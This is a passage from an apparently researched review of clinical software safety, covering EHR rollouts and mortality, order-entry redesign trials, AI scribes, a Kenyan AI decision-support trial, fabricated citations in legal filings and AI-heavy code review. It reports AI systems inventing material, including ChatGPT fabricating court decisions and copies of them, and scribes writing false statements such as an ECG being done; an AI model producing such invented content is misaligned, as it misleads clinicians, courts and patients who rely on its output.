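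The example also leaves out what the GP would have written herself. One scribe company's study found invented content in 31% of its AI notes and 20% of doctors' own notes on the same consultations. A study of five standard cases compared eleven AI scribes with eighteen human note-takers and found the human notes better on every measure. Neither study used the same review standard as Fox and colleagues, so subtracting either study's results from the 31.3% would not show how many errors the scribe adds.

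### A quiet room and a known answer

Tests leave out much of what causes errors in real work. Interruptions led to most of the wrong-patient orders that Adelman's group confirmed, but doctors in simulations can usually work without interruption.

The frequency of errors is artificial too. In the experiment with drafted messages, four of the 18 drafts were wrong, or more than one in five. A doctor who finds an error in the second draft has good reason to read the third closely. If real drafts were wrong one time in a hundred, she would probably check less carefully and miss a larger share of the errors, although there would be far fewer to miss. On the other hand, she would know the patient and have to live with the consequences of a mistake, which could help her catch more errors.

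A test result also goes out of date. Leapfrog repeats its test every year, and the hospital that had left its alerts off for months shows why this is necessary. The scribe audit mixed notes from June 2026 with notes from August, and none of the three companies provided a version number, so the researchers could not tell whether the products had changed in between. MedStar is planning a recurring test for its AI tools, modelled on Leapfrog's. The test would reveal unannounced changes if the hospital kept its review standard the same between rounds.

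The planted errors add an estimate of how often over-reliance leads doctors to miss a mistake, though only in messages and only from 20 people. The ordering tests measure whether the software gives a warning, so they provide little evidence about over-reliance. The forgotten alerts are an example of silent change in health records. The scribes' missing version numbers do not change the grade for AI assistants, which is still "argued only".

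The scribe audit also shows one way a handoff can get lost. When a note wrongly says that an ECG has been done, nobody has a reason to book it, just as the night doctor had no reason to check on Mr Hale. All three scribes made this kind of error. Nobody has yet followed such a note through a clinic to see whether the ECG gets done.

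## Trials and outcome comparisons

A hospital could have all ten failure modes and still be safer than it was with paper records, if the software prevented more harm than it caused. To find out, researchers compare the number of deaths, injuries or errors with and without the software. The easiest comparison covers one hospital for some months before and after the switch, but it attributes to the software the effects of everything else that changed in those months, such as sicker patients or new staff. A stronger design adds hospitals that did not switch, and the strongest assigns clinicians to the software at random.

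### Deaths after a six-day rollout

Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh installed Cerner's order entry system hospital-wide over six days in October 2002. Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005), in *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation*, expected fewer deaths among children transferred from other hospitals for specialist care. Mortality among these children rose from 2.80% (39 of 1,394) in the 13 months before the switch to 6.57% (36 of 548) in the five months after it. At the earlier rate, about 15 of the 548 would have died. After adjusting for other factors linked to death, the researchers estimated that the odds of dying were 3.28 times as high after the switch (plausible range 1.94 to 5.55).

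Delays in giving urgent drugs are the likely explanation. Doctors had been able to write orders while a child was still on the way, but the software accepted orders only for patients already registered. According to The Hospitalist's *Code Pink* (2006), the hospital also had no working order sets (ready-made bundles of orders for common situations), a nurse had to activate each order, and the pharmacy had to process it before the nurse could get the drug. The new routine also took doctors and nurses away from the bedside. Joseph Carcillo, one of the researchers, told Relias Media that an order that took seconds on paper could take 10 to 20 clicks for a child entering intensive care. Doctors could not add orders while a pharmacist had the record open. Nurses, who used to take emergency drugs straight from a dispensing cabinet, now needed an order in the computer first.

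The computers also froze at times, which is a component fault. The other problems were an interaction failure, because each step was a sensible check but together the steps delayed treatment. Another team at the same hospital had reported fewer drug injuries after the switch. Both results could be right, since a check that catches wrong doses also takes time, which can harm children who need treatment immediately.

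Han and colleagues wrote that their design could not establish cause and effect. The later period ran only from October to March, when the mix of illnesses differs, but a comparison of matching five-month periods still showed a rise. *Code Pink* also notes that transferred children may not represent the whole hospital. A commentary, *Does Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Kill Sick Kids?* (2007), accepts only a possible association but criticises the rollout, in which clinicians trained three months before using the software.

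### The same software in Seattle and Stanford

Seattle's children's hospital installed the same Cerner system about a year later, after its leaders reviewed Pittsburgh's problems with people who had experienced them. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Computerized provider order entry implementation* (2011), Seattle prepared standard order sets, kept a way to get emergency drugs outside the software, and told doctors and nurses to keep talking face to face. Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues (2006), in *Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation*, found that deaths in Seattle's children's intensive care unit fell slightly, by an amount that chance could explain.

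Lucile Packard Children's Hospital at Stanford switched to computerized order entry in November 2007. Longhurst and colleagues reported that the hospital's adjusted death rate then fell by 20%, or about 36 fewer deaths in 18 months. The plausible range for the fall was from almost no change (0.8%) to 40%.

| Hospital | Patients | Died before | Died after | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | Children transferred from other hospitals | 2.80% | 6.57% | Six-day rollout, no orders before arrival |
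| Seattle | Children's intensive care | 4.22% | 3.46% | Order sets, emergency drugs outside the software |
| Montefiore, New York | Children's and newborn intensive care | 3.16% | 2.41% | Tailored to each unit, with extensive technical support |
| Stanford | Whole children's hospital | 1.01 per 100 discharges | 0.72 per 100 discharges | Heavy customisation, deaths tracked for the board |

The Montefiore figures come from *Mortality before and after initiation*, and that fall in mortality could also be chance. The percentages in different rows cover different kinds of patients. Only 57% of the transferred children in Pittsburgh needed intensive care, while everyone in the Seattle study did. The Seattle study also included only 284 transferred children, the group studied in Pittsburgh, so it could have missed a modest rise in their mortality, although the observed rate fell from 9.6% to 6.29%.

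The drop in deaths at Stanford has an obvious alternative explanation. Becker's Hospital Review's *CPOE May Reduce Mortality Rates, Calif. Study Finds* reports that deaths had already fallen once, after the hospital set up rapid response teams in 2005 to rush to patients who were getting worse. Stanford Medicine (2010) also acknowledged that other initiatives may have contributed.

Christopher Longhurst, interviewed in Healthcare Innovation's *CPOE and Patient Safety* (2013), gives the most plausible explanation for the two extremes. Stanford's drug injuries did not fall significantly, but urgent drugs, scans and laboratory results reached patients faster after the switch. Longhurst suspected that this saved lives, and that slower treatment had caused deaths in Pittsburgh. He also said that Pittsburgh's rise occurred entirely in the first three months, and that the hospital later reversed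 it.

Stanford's rollout was also "big-bang", according to Today's Hospitalist's *Finally, some good news about CPOE*, so the speed of Pittsburgh's rollout, which people often blame, cannot explain the difference alone. Preparation for emergencies fits the evidence better, but four hospitals are too few to prove it. The researchers' jobs may also help explain the difference. Longhurst and Mark Del Beccaro were their hospitals' chief medical information officers and had a stake in the software, while Han's team came from the intensive care doctors who had to use it.

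### Hundreds of hospitals, then thousands

Barnett, Mehrotra and Jena (2016), in *Adverse inpatient outcomes*, addressed the main weakness of these studies by adding a comparison group. They followed Medicare patients at 17 US hospitals for 90 days before and after a new EHR went live, and at 399 other hospitals in the same regions over the same dates. If deaths rise equally in both groups, the likely cause is a bad flu season or another shared factor. Only a larger rise at the 17 hospitals would be evidence that the software caused harm.

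At those 17 hospitals, deaths within 30 days of admission rose from 6.74% to 7.15%. Relative to the comparison hospitals, changes in deaths, readmissions and safety events were not statistically significant. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the study included only hospitals that switched in a single day, so the result is directly relevant to fears about abrupt rollouts.

The study is less reassuring about small effects. The raw rise of 0.41 percentage points would mean about 108 extra deaths among the 26,453 admissions after the switch. The study could not show that the software caused them, or rule out a smaller effect. An average over 17 hospitals could also hide one that did as badly as the Pittsburgh hospital. In addition, most Medicare patients are elderly people who do not need a drug within minutes of arriving.

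Over a longer period, the outcomes associated with EHRs improve. *Electronic Health Records Associated With Lower Hospital Mortality* (Lin, Jha and Adler-Milstein, 2018) compared 30-day death rates from 2008 to 2013 with the number of EHR functions at each of 3,249 hospitals, for patients aged 65 or over with any of 15 common conditions. Each function already in place at the start was associated with a death rate 0.11 percentage points higher. That gap shrank by 0.09 points a year as the functions matured, so on average it would close in about 15 months. Each function adopted during the study was associated with a fall of 0.21 points a year.

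Small and non-teaching hospitals gained most. UCSF's *Hospital Quality Improves Over Time with EHRs, Study Finds* (2018) reports the researchers' guess that large hospitals already had quality programmes, while the new records may have prompted wider improvements at small ones. If so, some of the benefit came from those other efforts, and buying the software would not automatically produce it. The benefits may grow over time while the irritations persist, which would reconcile this study with an earlier telephone survey by Ash and colleagues, in which hospitals with long experience of order entry complained as much as newcomers.

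Other large comparisons mostly give similar results. Lee, Kuo and Goodwin (2013), in *The effect of electronic medical record adoption on outcomes in US hospitals*, found that 30-day deaths were 0.182 percent lower after adoption at 708 hospitals. *Effect of electronic records on mortality among patients*, a systematic review, covers 54 comparisons: 23 showed a significant fall in deaths, 29 no clear effect and two a rise. This tally gives small, weak studies the same weight as national ones. Still, if interaction failures had made computerised hospitals deadlier overall than paper ones, more than two of the 54 comparisons should have found a rise in deaths.

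### Fewer errors, but how many fewer injuries?

The evidence on drug errors looks stronger. *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events* pools 16 studies of acute care hospitals and finds 54% fewer medication errors with order entry than with paper. Six of those studies also counted preventable drug injuries, which fell by 53%. Thirteen of the 16 were before-and-after studies and share the weaknesses of the Pittsburgh and Stanford studies.

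Errors have usually fallen more clearly than injuries. *Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) with Clinical Decision Support Systems (CDSSs)* (Kaushal and Bates, 2001) reviews a study at Brigham and Women's Hospital in which serious medication errors fell by 55%. Preventable injuries fell by 17%, which could have been due to chance. AHRQ PSNet reports that at a children's hospital, fewer serious errors reached patients but drug injuries did not fall overall.

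Injuries are rare, so a study needs many patients to detect a change in them. Results also depend on how a study defines an error. An order that omits how the patient should take the drug counts as a medication error, even if the nurse knows that it is a tablet. Order entry removes such errors almost automatically because it rejects incomplete orders.

### Repairs that researchers tested

The potassium errors at Brigham and Women's are the clearest case of a screen that caused errors and a redesign that ended them. David Bates's team counted errors on three medical units for seven to ten weeks in each of four years, one before order entry and three after. Medication errors fell 81% over the study, but dose errors first rose, from 81 on paper to 90 and then 114. Potassium chloride accounted for 77 of the 90 and 101 of the 114. Kaushal and Bates attribute the rise to the structure of the ordering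 screen and call the fault easy to fix.

Staff caught nearly all the potassium errors before they reached a patient, but the fault remained from one year's count to a later one. After the hospital revised the potassium screens, the last count found no potassium dose errors, but dose errors with other drugs had risen from 13 to 40. Not every hospital learned the lesson, as the potassium overdose in New York showed.

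Checks on the patient's identity have had a fairer test. Adelman and colleagues randomly assigned 4,028 clinicians at Montefiore to order as usual, to click a box confirming the patient's name, or to retype the patient's initials, sex and age before ordering. They counted orders that a clinician cancelled and quickly placed for another patient. Clicking lowered the odds of such an event by 16%, and retyping lowered them by 40%. Clinicians can click by reflex, as they can when dismissing an alert, but they have to look at the patient's details to retype them.

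Many hospitals had tried to prevent wrong-patient orders by limiting how many records a clinician could have open at once. From October 2015 to April 2017, Adelman's group randomly assigned 3,356 clinicians at a New York health system to work with one open record or with up to four. The Hospitalist reports no significant difference in wrong-patient orders in the wards, clinics or emergency departments. Clinicians who could open four records had only one open in 66% of their ordering sessions, so the groups differed less than intended, and the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

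The error with Mr Boyd's blood thinner shows why a limit on open charts may do little. Under a one-chart rule, the doctor would have closed Mr Hale's chart to answer the caller's question about Mr Boyd, then typed her order into the only chart on the screen. Retyping the patient's age and initials would have given her a chance to notice the mistake. In an editorial summarised by EP Monthly, Robert Wachter and others add that a limit probably slows doctors down and could lead to other kinds of errors.

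*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a trial of one possible remedy for ignored warnings, an alert that doctors could not simply click past. Brian Strom's team ran the trial at two Philadelphia hospitals in 2006 and 2007. The alert concerned warfarin, a blood thinner, and the antibiotic that the boy in San Francisco took, which together can cause bleeding. Under the existing policy, a pharmacist phoned the prescriber. The new alert blocked the order unless the doctor called the pharmacy or typed that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia.

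The team randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to the block or the usual phone call. Clinicians gave the desired response, not placing the order again within ten minutes, after 57% of the 194 blocks and 13.5% of 148 comparable orders in the phone-call group. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then steadily declined, so even a near-total block seems to become less effective over time.

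The block also stopped treatment that patients needed. One patient waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient who needed it to prevent infection did not get it. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three. The team found no infections or clots caused by the delays, but the university's ethics board ended the trial early. The board had at first doubted whether it was ethical to deny the alert to the comparison group. Nobody counted how many bleeds the block prevented, so the hospitals may have given up an alert that did more good than harm.

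### AI scribes: time, exhaustion and notes

Most randomised trials of AI scribes measure whether doctors save time or feel better. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) describes one of the first, in which 238 outpatient doctors in 14 specialties used Microsoft's DAX, Nabla, or no scribe. Only Nabla's users spent significantly less time on notes than the doctors without a scribe. HealthDay's *AI-based ambient scribes may reduce physician documentation time, burnout* reports that DAX users' time on notes fell 1.7%, which could be due to chance. Both scribe groups scored between two and three points better on a measure of stress and burnout with a 40-point range.

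The trial recorded one mild adverse event. Doctors rated how often they saw clinically significant inaccuracies, and the averages were 2.7 and 2.8 on a five-point scale, which correspond to "occasionally". These ratings are probably underestimates, because doctors missed many planted errors in the drafted-reply experiment. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that the researchers want longer studies that measure the quality of care at several institutions.

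Afshar and colleagues ran another randomised trial, which Consultant360 summarises. The AI scribe reduced exhaustion but did not significantly increase professional fulfilment. Average scores for note quality ranged from 3.97 to 4.99 out of five, and the researchers saw no drift in the software's performance during the trial. If the maker had silently changed the scribe for the worse, the scores should have fallen. However, this evidence covers one product in one trial, and an average of 4.9 could still hide an occasional dangerous note.

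The largest recent study of AI scribes appeared in *JAMA* in April 2026 and covered five academic medical centres. 2 Minute Medicine's *Ambient artificial intelligence scribes reduce clinician documentation time* gives the saving as 16 minutes of documentation per visit. That unit is almost certainly wrong, because a doctor with 15 visits a day would save four hours, yet the clinicians in the study added only about one visit every two weeks. A saving of 16 minutes over a working day is much more plausible.

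None of these studies used patients' health as a main outcome. The ISRCTN registration of a later trial, *Impact of Ambient AI scribe tools on patient experience*, describes a "critical evidence gap" about what scribes do for patients.

### An assistant that reads the note in Nairobi

The strongest test of an AI assistant on patients comes from 16 clinics in and around Nairobi run by Penda Health, a private company. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, see most patients there without a doctor. Penda built a tool called AI Consult into its EHR. As the officer types, OpenAI's GPT-4o receives the entry without the patient's identifying details and returns advice on diagnosis and treatment, with a red alert for anything it rates as wrong or harmful. The advice appears without the officer asking for it, and the officer may ignore it.

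An earlier study of 39,849 visits, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. A randomised trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), then tested whether patients did better. It assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. An expert panel decided which patients' treatment had failed within 14 days.

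Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the comparison group (2.0%). The groups were spread unevenly across clinics, with one contributing 90 AI patients and 585 others, so the researchers adjusted for clinic and clinician. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the range was from 45% lower to 8% higher, or from 13 fewer failures to one more per 1,000 patients. The tool caused no detectable increase in treatment failure, and any benefit was modest.

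Reviewers examined notes from 2,000 visits and were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis and an appropriate treatment plan in the AI group. Similarly, early research on order entry showed a drop in errors well before anyone could show a drop in injuries. Michigan Public (2026) describes an infant with an abnormal heart sound. Njeri, a clinical officer, referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri credits AI Consult and says the child "would have just gone home". A trial in which about 2% of treatments fail could easily miss a benefit limited to a few such cases, especially if it tracks outcomes for only 14 days.

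The officers' responses to the red alerts are the most relevant result for the failure modes. Experts reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and judged the tool's output definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts thought the officer's decision was unjustified in 716 cases.

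This is a documented case of people ignoring an AI's warnings in real work, so the recurrence grade is "seen in practice". The cause looks different, however, because clinicians in US hospitals learned to dismiss alerts after seeing so many irrelevant ones, while most of this tool's warnings were sound. The officers may have been short of time, distrusted the tool, or known something they had not typed. The same figures weaken the case that officers relied too much on this tool, since they would then have followed more of its advice. Over-reliance on drafted text is a separate matter, because a draft goes into the record unless somebody changes it, while this advice requires somebody to act.

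### Colonoscopies after the AI was switched off

Of all failure modes, skill loss is the one that trials of a few months are least likely to find. Agweyu and colleagues warn that long reliance on automated reasoning could erode clinicians' skills, and cite a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues. Doctors at four Polish centres had begun using AI that marks possible growths on the live video. The study compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648).

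If the AI was the cause, experienced doctors lost some of their ability within months. That is worrying because a missed adenoma causes no symptoms for years. But this is another before-and-after study, so a heavier workload or a different mix of patients could account for part of the fall. Some doctors may also have kept their skill but looked less carefully, which might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

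The colonoscopy tool reads images and is not built on a language model, so the study does not document skill loss from an AI assistant as defined here. It does show that the concern is more than opinion. The grade for AI assistants stays at "argued only", though the argument is now much stronger. A direct test would take the assistant away from randomly chosen clinicians after months of use and compare their unaided work with that of colleagues who never had it. The clinical officers in Kenya would be good candidates, since expert reviewers have already graded notes from both groups.

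### How many patients a harm study needs

The AI studies measured very different things, and few of them measured harm.

| Study | Tool | Main measure | Evidence on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* | Two scribes | Time spent on notes | Doctors' impressions of errors, one mild adverse event |
| Afshar and colleagues | A scribe | Exhaustion and fulfilment | Scores for note quality |
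| Five-centre study in *JAMA* | Scribes | Time and number of visits | Not designed to measure harm |
| *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* | AI Consult | Diagnostic and treatment errors | The errors themselves |
| Agweyu and colleagues | AI Consult | Treatment failure within 14 days | Deaths, hospital admissions, unsafe advice |
| Budzyń and colleagues | Image-reading AI | Adenomas found without the AI | Missed growths |

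Only the Kenyan trial compared deaths. Its random assignment guards against the confounding that affects the Pittsburgh and Stanford studies, but the trial recorded too few events to show whether the AI helped or harmed patients. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the other group died or went to hospital, a result compatible with anything from a 70% cut in the odds to a near doubling. Simulations suggested that detecting a modest difference would take more than 100,000 patients, over ten times as many as the trial enrolled, and its organisers decided not to extend it.

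No study of AI is yet comparable to those by Han, Barnett or Lin. A study like Barnett's is feasible for AI scribes, because most US hospitals on Epic have adopted one and Medicare already records deaths. But researchers would need a start date for each hospital, which is hard to define where doctors take up scribes one by one. The comparison group of hospitals without scribes is also shrinking, and models change during a study. Agweyu and colleagues tested the May 2025 release of GPT-4o and describe their result as a benchmark for its time. Even a large study of deaths could miss the effects of scribes, because a false allergy in a note may not matter until an emergency years later.

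Agents that place orders are easier to study, because errors are far more common than deaths. By studying about 4,000 clinicians, Adelman's group got a clear answer about the effect of retyping a patient's details, without waiting for anyone to be hurt. A hospital could randomly assign doctors to agents that do or don't make them retype the patient's details before each order, then count the wrong-patient orders in each group.

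## Does the record carry over to AI and to other professions?

Nearly all of the evidence so far comes from hospitals and clinics, and most of it concerns software that did not generate text. How well it predicts failures of AI assistants depends on how closely hospitals are repeating the conditions that made EHRs risky, and on how much language models change the risks. Law and software development offer a partial test because lawyers and programmers use the same kinds of AI but have no drug rounds or night shifts. If a failure mode also appears in their work, hospital conditions alone can't explain it.

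### What hospitals are repeating

Poon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Déjà Vu?*, compare the current rush into AI with the years after the HITECH Act, the 2009 US law that drove the adoption of EHRs. The rush to adopt EHRs led to burnout, workarounds and mixed effects on safety. They see three differences this time: different laws and regulations, a workforce with less capacity to absorb new work, and a faster pace of change. The last two suggest that things could go worse. Their five lessons are to respect the human element, build strong governance, adapt leadership and culture, prepare the workforce and build for the long term. They base these lessons on their own experience and published research, but the lessons are so general that few hospitals would disagree with them.

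A more specific similarity is that clinicians still sign for things they did not produce. Brady (2026), in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts*, reports that clinicians are responsible for mistakes in their notes even when AI wrote the notes. No public malpractice case has involved an AI scribe, but a doctor and lawyer whom Brady interviewed warned that there could be cases that aren't public. The San Francisco doctor who ordered 38 tablets had typed the number 160 herself, whereas a clinician using a scribe can be responsible for a sentence she has never read.

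Health systems are also deploying algorithms with little evidence that they improve outcomes or even do no harm, according to a *JAMA* report summarised in Medical Economics' *JAMA medicine is flying blind on AI*. Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former president of the AMA, blames the trouble with EHRs on the absence of doctors from their design. Robeznieks, in *In the push for AI in health care, avoid EHR rollout mistakes*, quotes his example of an 81-year-old patient who had to sit up and lean over her trolley to sign a consent form on a wheeled computer. A signature pad would have spared her this, but someone had to watch a patient sign to learn that one was needed.

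Liability is the third resemblance. Contracts for EHRs typically include a "hold-harmless" clause, under which the hospital pays if the software contributes to an injury. Raj Ratwani of MedStar Health told Healthcare Innovation that this creates an "asymmetric risk" between hospitals and vendors, and that new state rules on AI are putting the burden on hospitals again. He expects this to limit adoption, but there is little sign of that so far, since most US hospitals on Epic already have an AI scribe. A more likely effect is that vendors learn less about harm, because a company that pays nothing for one injury has less reason to look for others like it. Cerner's customers had been discussing lost orders on its help forum for six years before the Spokane hospital switched to its software.

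The AMA wants accountability to rest with whoever is best placed to know a system's risks and reduce them, such as its developer or an employer who makes doctors use it. The AMA represents doctors, who would benefit, but its argument is sound for faults that a doctor cannot see. Moving all liability to the vendor, however, would give doctors even less reason to read their notes. Ratwani's proposal to share responsibility avoids both extremes, but it leaves open how a court would divide the blame for a false sentence that the software wrote and the doctor approved.

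### Published advice

The best-known recommendations come from two researchers who spent years studying EHR failures, Sittig and Singh (2025), in *Recommendations to ensure safety of AI in real-world clinical care*. According to UTHealth Houston's *New guidance for ensuring AI safety in clinical care published in JAMA* (2024), they advise hospitals to:

- test AI tools in real working conditions
- set up a committee of experts from several fields to approve tools and monitor them
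- train clinicians, and tell patients when AI plays a part in their care
- keep an inventory of all AI systems and evaluate them regularly
- have a procedure for switching off a faulty system and returning to manual work

The EHR record supports local testing most strongly, because hospitals with the same product had very different error rates. An inventory would help with silent changes if it recorded version numbers. A hospital can switch a tool off and return to manual work only if its staff still know how to do that work, and they would gradually lose the skill. The advice draws on expert opinion, existing research and experience with health software. Nobody has compared hospitals that follow it with hospitals that don't.

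National rules are some way off. In March, the National Academy of Medicine (2026) began work on a US strategy for AI and patient safety, with a public comment period to follow. Ratwani doubts that federal policy could keep up with the technology and suggests that a partnership between government and industry could evaluate tools uniformly.

### Five differences in the technology

Poon and colleagues describe differences in setting, but the strongest objections to the comparison concern the tools. The table gives the likely effect of five differences on the failure modes. Most entries are predictions based on how the tools work.

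| How AI assistants differ | More likely | Less likely | Little changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| They write fluently, and the output can vary from run to run | Over-reliance, copied error, silent change | Wrong selection from menus | Lost handoff |
| One tool does many jobs | Workaround, over-reliance | Fragmented view | Ignored warnings |
| Models improve within months | Silent change, skill loss | Copied error | Lost handoff, displaced conversation |
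| AI can check records and other AI | Ignored warnings, displaced conversation | Wrong selection, fragmented view, copied error | Workaround |
| Agents act without a person at each step | Lost handoff, displaced conversation, skill loss | Ignored warnings | Copied error |

Pasted text in a chart often carries clues to its origin, such as an old date or another doctor's phrasing. A language model removes these clues. Its output also varies between runs, which makes errors harder to study. Philadelphia's list of doses misled doctors in the same way every day, so fieldworkers could find the fault and a programmer could have fixed it. A model may summarise the same chart correctly one day and wrongly the next, so passing one test proves little, and users may not notice when an update makes the model worse.

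Chat assistants are harder to test than order entry, which had a definite job that Leapfrog could check with a penicillin order. A chat assistant may both summarise research for a doctor and suggest a dose, and its success at the first task is weak evidence about the second. Staff will also find uses that nobody approved. But a tool that can read everything could bring together facts that a hospital keeps in separate places. The warning rules missed Mr Boyd's ulcer because it was recorded in a typed note, which a language model can read.

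AI models are improving quickly, which is the best reason to distrust old error rates, including several from earlier tests of AI drafts. Better models make fewer errors of their own, though people may also check their work less. The gain in accuracy may well outweigh the reduced checking, but hospitals can't assume it will.

EHRs have no real counterpart to an AI that checks other work. *Maximizing the ability of health IT and AI to improve patient safety* (Singh, Sittig and Classen, 2025) includes measuring safety and predicting harmful events among the areas where AI needs careful study. An AI that read the whole chart might have flagged a blood thinner for a man with a bleeding ulcer, which a bar-code scanner cannot do. But each flag is another alert, and Kenya's clinical officers often ignored sound advice. Colleagues may also talk less about each other's work once software has checked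 it.

AI agents change the comparison most. A doctor who signs a draft has a chance to catch its errors, even if she reviews it poorly. If an agent completes ten steps on one instruction, she can check its work only at the beginning and the end, and the agent may pass work to another agent without anyone seeing the handover. People would also have fewer prompts to dismiss, but only because the agent would act without asking for their approval.

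### Invented cases in court

A lawyer signs each brief, and the opposing side and the judge can look up every earlier court decision it cites. In 2023, two New York lawyers filed a brief in *Mata v. Avianca* that cited at least six decisions ChatGPT had invented. When the other side couldn't find them, the lawyers submitted what they said were copies, which ChatGPT had also made up. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of rulings on material invented by AI, includes this account.

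Damien Charlotin's database of hallucinations in legal filings had grown to 2,334 cases by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people who represent themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). The quarterly count fell from 462 to 435 to 376 over the first three quarters of this year, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools for the decline.

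The fall is probably real but smaller than it looks, because Charlotin seems to add many rulings to the database weeks or months after courts issue them. The database held 1,455 cases on May 17, but if the quarterly figures go by the date of the ruling, the later counts imply that courts had issued about 1,600 such rulings by then. The counts for recent quarters will therefore grow. Like hospital incident reports, the database misses errors that nobody noticed, and it also leaves out those that no court addressed. Charlotin thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. He may be right, but nobody has counted AI-assisted filings, so the rate of such cases is unknown.

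Penalties have been getting heavier in some courts. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a New York judge who ended a case as a sanction, then ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had found the errors. In a Massachusetts insurance dispute, a judge barred a California lawyer from representing the plaintiffs and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs (Law360, *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*).

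Lawyers have known since *Mata* that they are responsible for invented cases in the filings they sign, yet hundreds have filed such cases since. This suggests that liability alone may not make doctors read the notes AI writes for them. Sanctions may still have prevented many other false filings, which no database would record.

### How the lawyers' checks failed

*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the Delaware case *Leiske v. Kidd*, describes a brief that contained invented quotations attributed to real cases, even though the law firm had taken precautions. Richard Rollo, who signed the brief, chaired the firm's AI subcommittee. He was leading a pilot of an AI search tool that the firm had not approved for general use, and he used it to help draft and condense arguments. He left the citation checking to a junior lawyer and a paralegal.

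The day after the defendants complained, the firm's side filed a correction. It removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of what the courts had decided. By Brinsa's account, the firm already had a policy on AI and had put over 200 of its staff through training. Rollo had to pay $2,500 out of his own pocket, but the court imposed no penalty on the firm.

The firm had a committee, a policy, training and a limited pilot, which is much of what Sittig and Singh recommend to hospitals. One failure doesn't show that these measures are useless, and a firm without them might have had more failures. But the errors got through because nobody compared the argument with the cited decisions. The correction was a new form of copied error, because the false claims survived an edit meant to remove them.

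In other cases the work was split between firms. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania describes a motion that one firm wrote without seeking input from the client's Pennsylvania lawyer. After the false citations came to light, the head of the firm admitted her wrongful reliance and fired a junior lawyer. The firing may have been fair, but it places the problem with the person closest to the error. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports on a Delaware case in which the local lawyer said he had received the brief at the last minute. He accepted responsibility anyway, and the judge fined only the other two lawyers.

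Some people may not realise that they are relying on AI. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), a blog post that quotes the *Guardian*, describes a senior prosecutor in England who cited a case that doesn't exist. The newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI answer to an internet search. A lawyer who has used search engines for twenty years might easily treat such an answer as one more search result. If that happened here, a familiar tool had changed without her noticing. But two High Court judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory", so the case doesn't settle whether she knew she was relying on AI.

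The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware mentions mistakes with AI by people ranging from junior lawyers to judges.

Opponents in court have a motive to look for each other's errors, a protection medicine lacks because no one has a similar interest in disproving a doctor's note. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes defendants who kept pressing after the plaintiff had filed several corrections, and finally asked the court for sanctions. Fake cases are also unusually easy to catch. Free Law Project, the non-profit that published Hicks's article, offers software that checks citations against more than 18 million in its records and flags any it can't find.

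Subtler errors are harder to catch. Hicks reports research in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points that the client did not need to give up, or relied on decisions that a court had set aside. A lookup tool will find the cited case and flag no problem. One new court rule, quoted in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), requires filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Software can do most of the work of checking that a case exists, but a lawyer has to read the case to check that it is cited accurately.

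### Twice as much code to review

Software companies usually have a second person review a change to a program before it goes live. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks this review at one company from January 2024 to April 2026, covering 802 developers and 196,212 changes. In June 2025 the company's head of technology told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by completed changes per engineer. Output reached roughly double its earlier level in the tenth month.

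Total changes grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The company relied mainly on AI reviewers to make up the difference.

| Share of changes that received | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A review by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| A review with a written comment from a person | About 39% | About 21% |
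| Approval by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |

By the end, about four changes in five went through without a written comment from a human reviewer. An approval without a comment is as ambiguous as an AI draft that a doctor sends unedited. The typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, while the number of approvals without comments roughly doubled. Reviewers seem more likely to have run out of time than to have lost interest.

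Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes than before, and AI-written changes were no more likely to be followed by a bug fix than by a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they point out that these measures miss many defects and would not show whether the code was becoming harder to maintain. The company had many new projects and an unlimited budget for AI tools, so a firm with old code and less money might fare differently.

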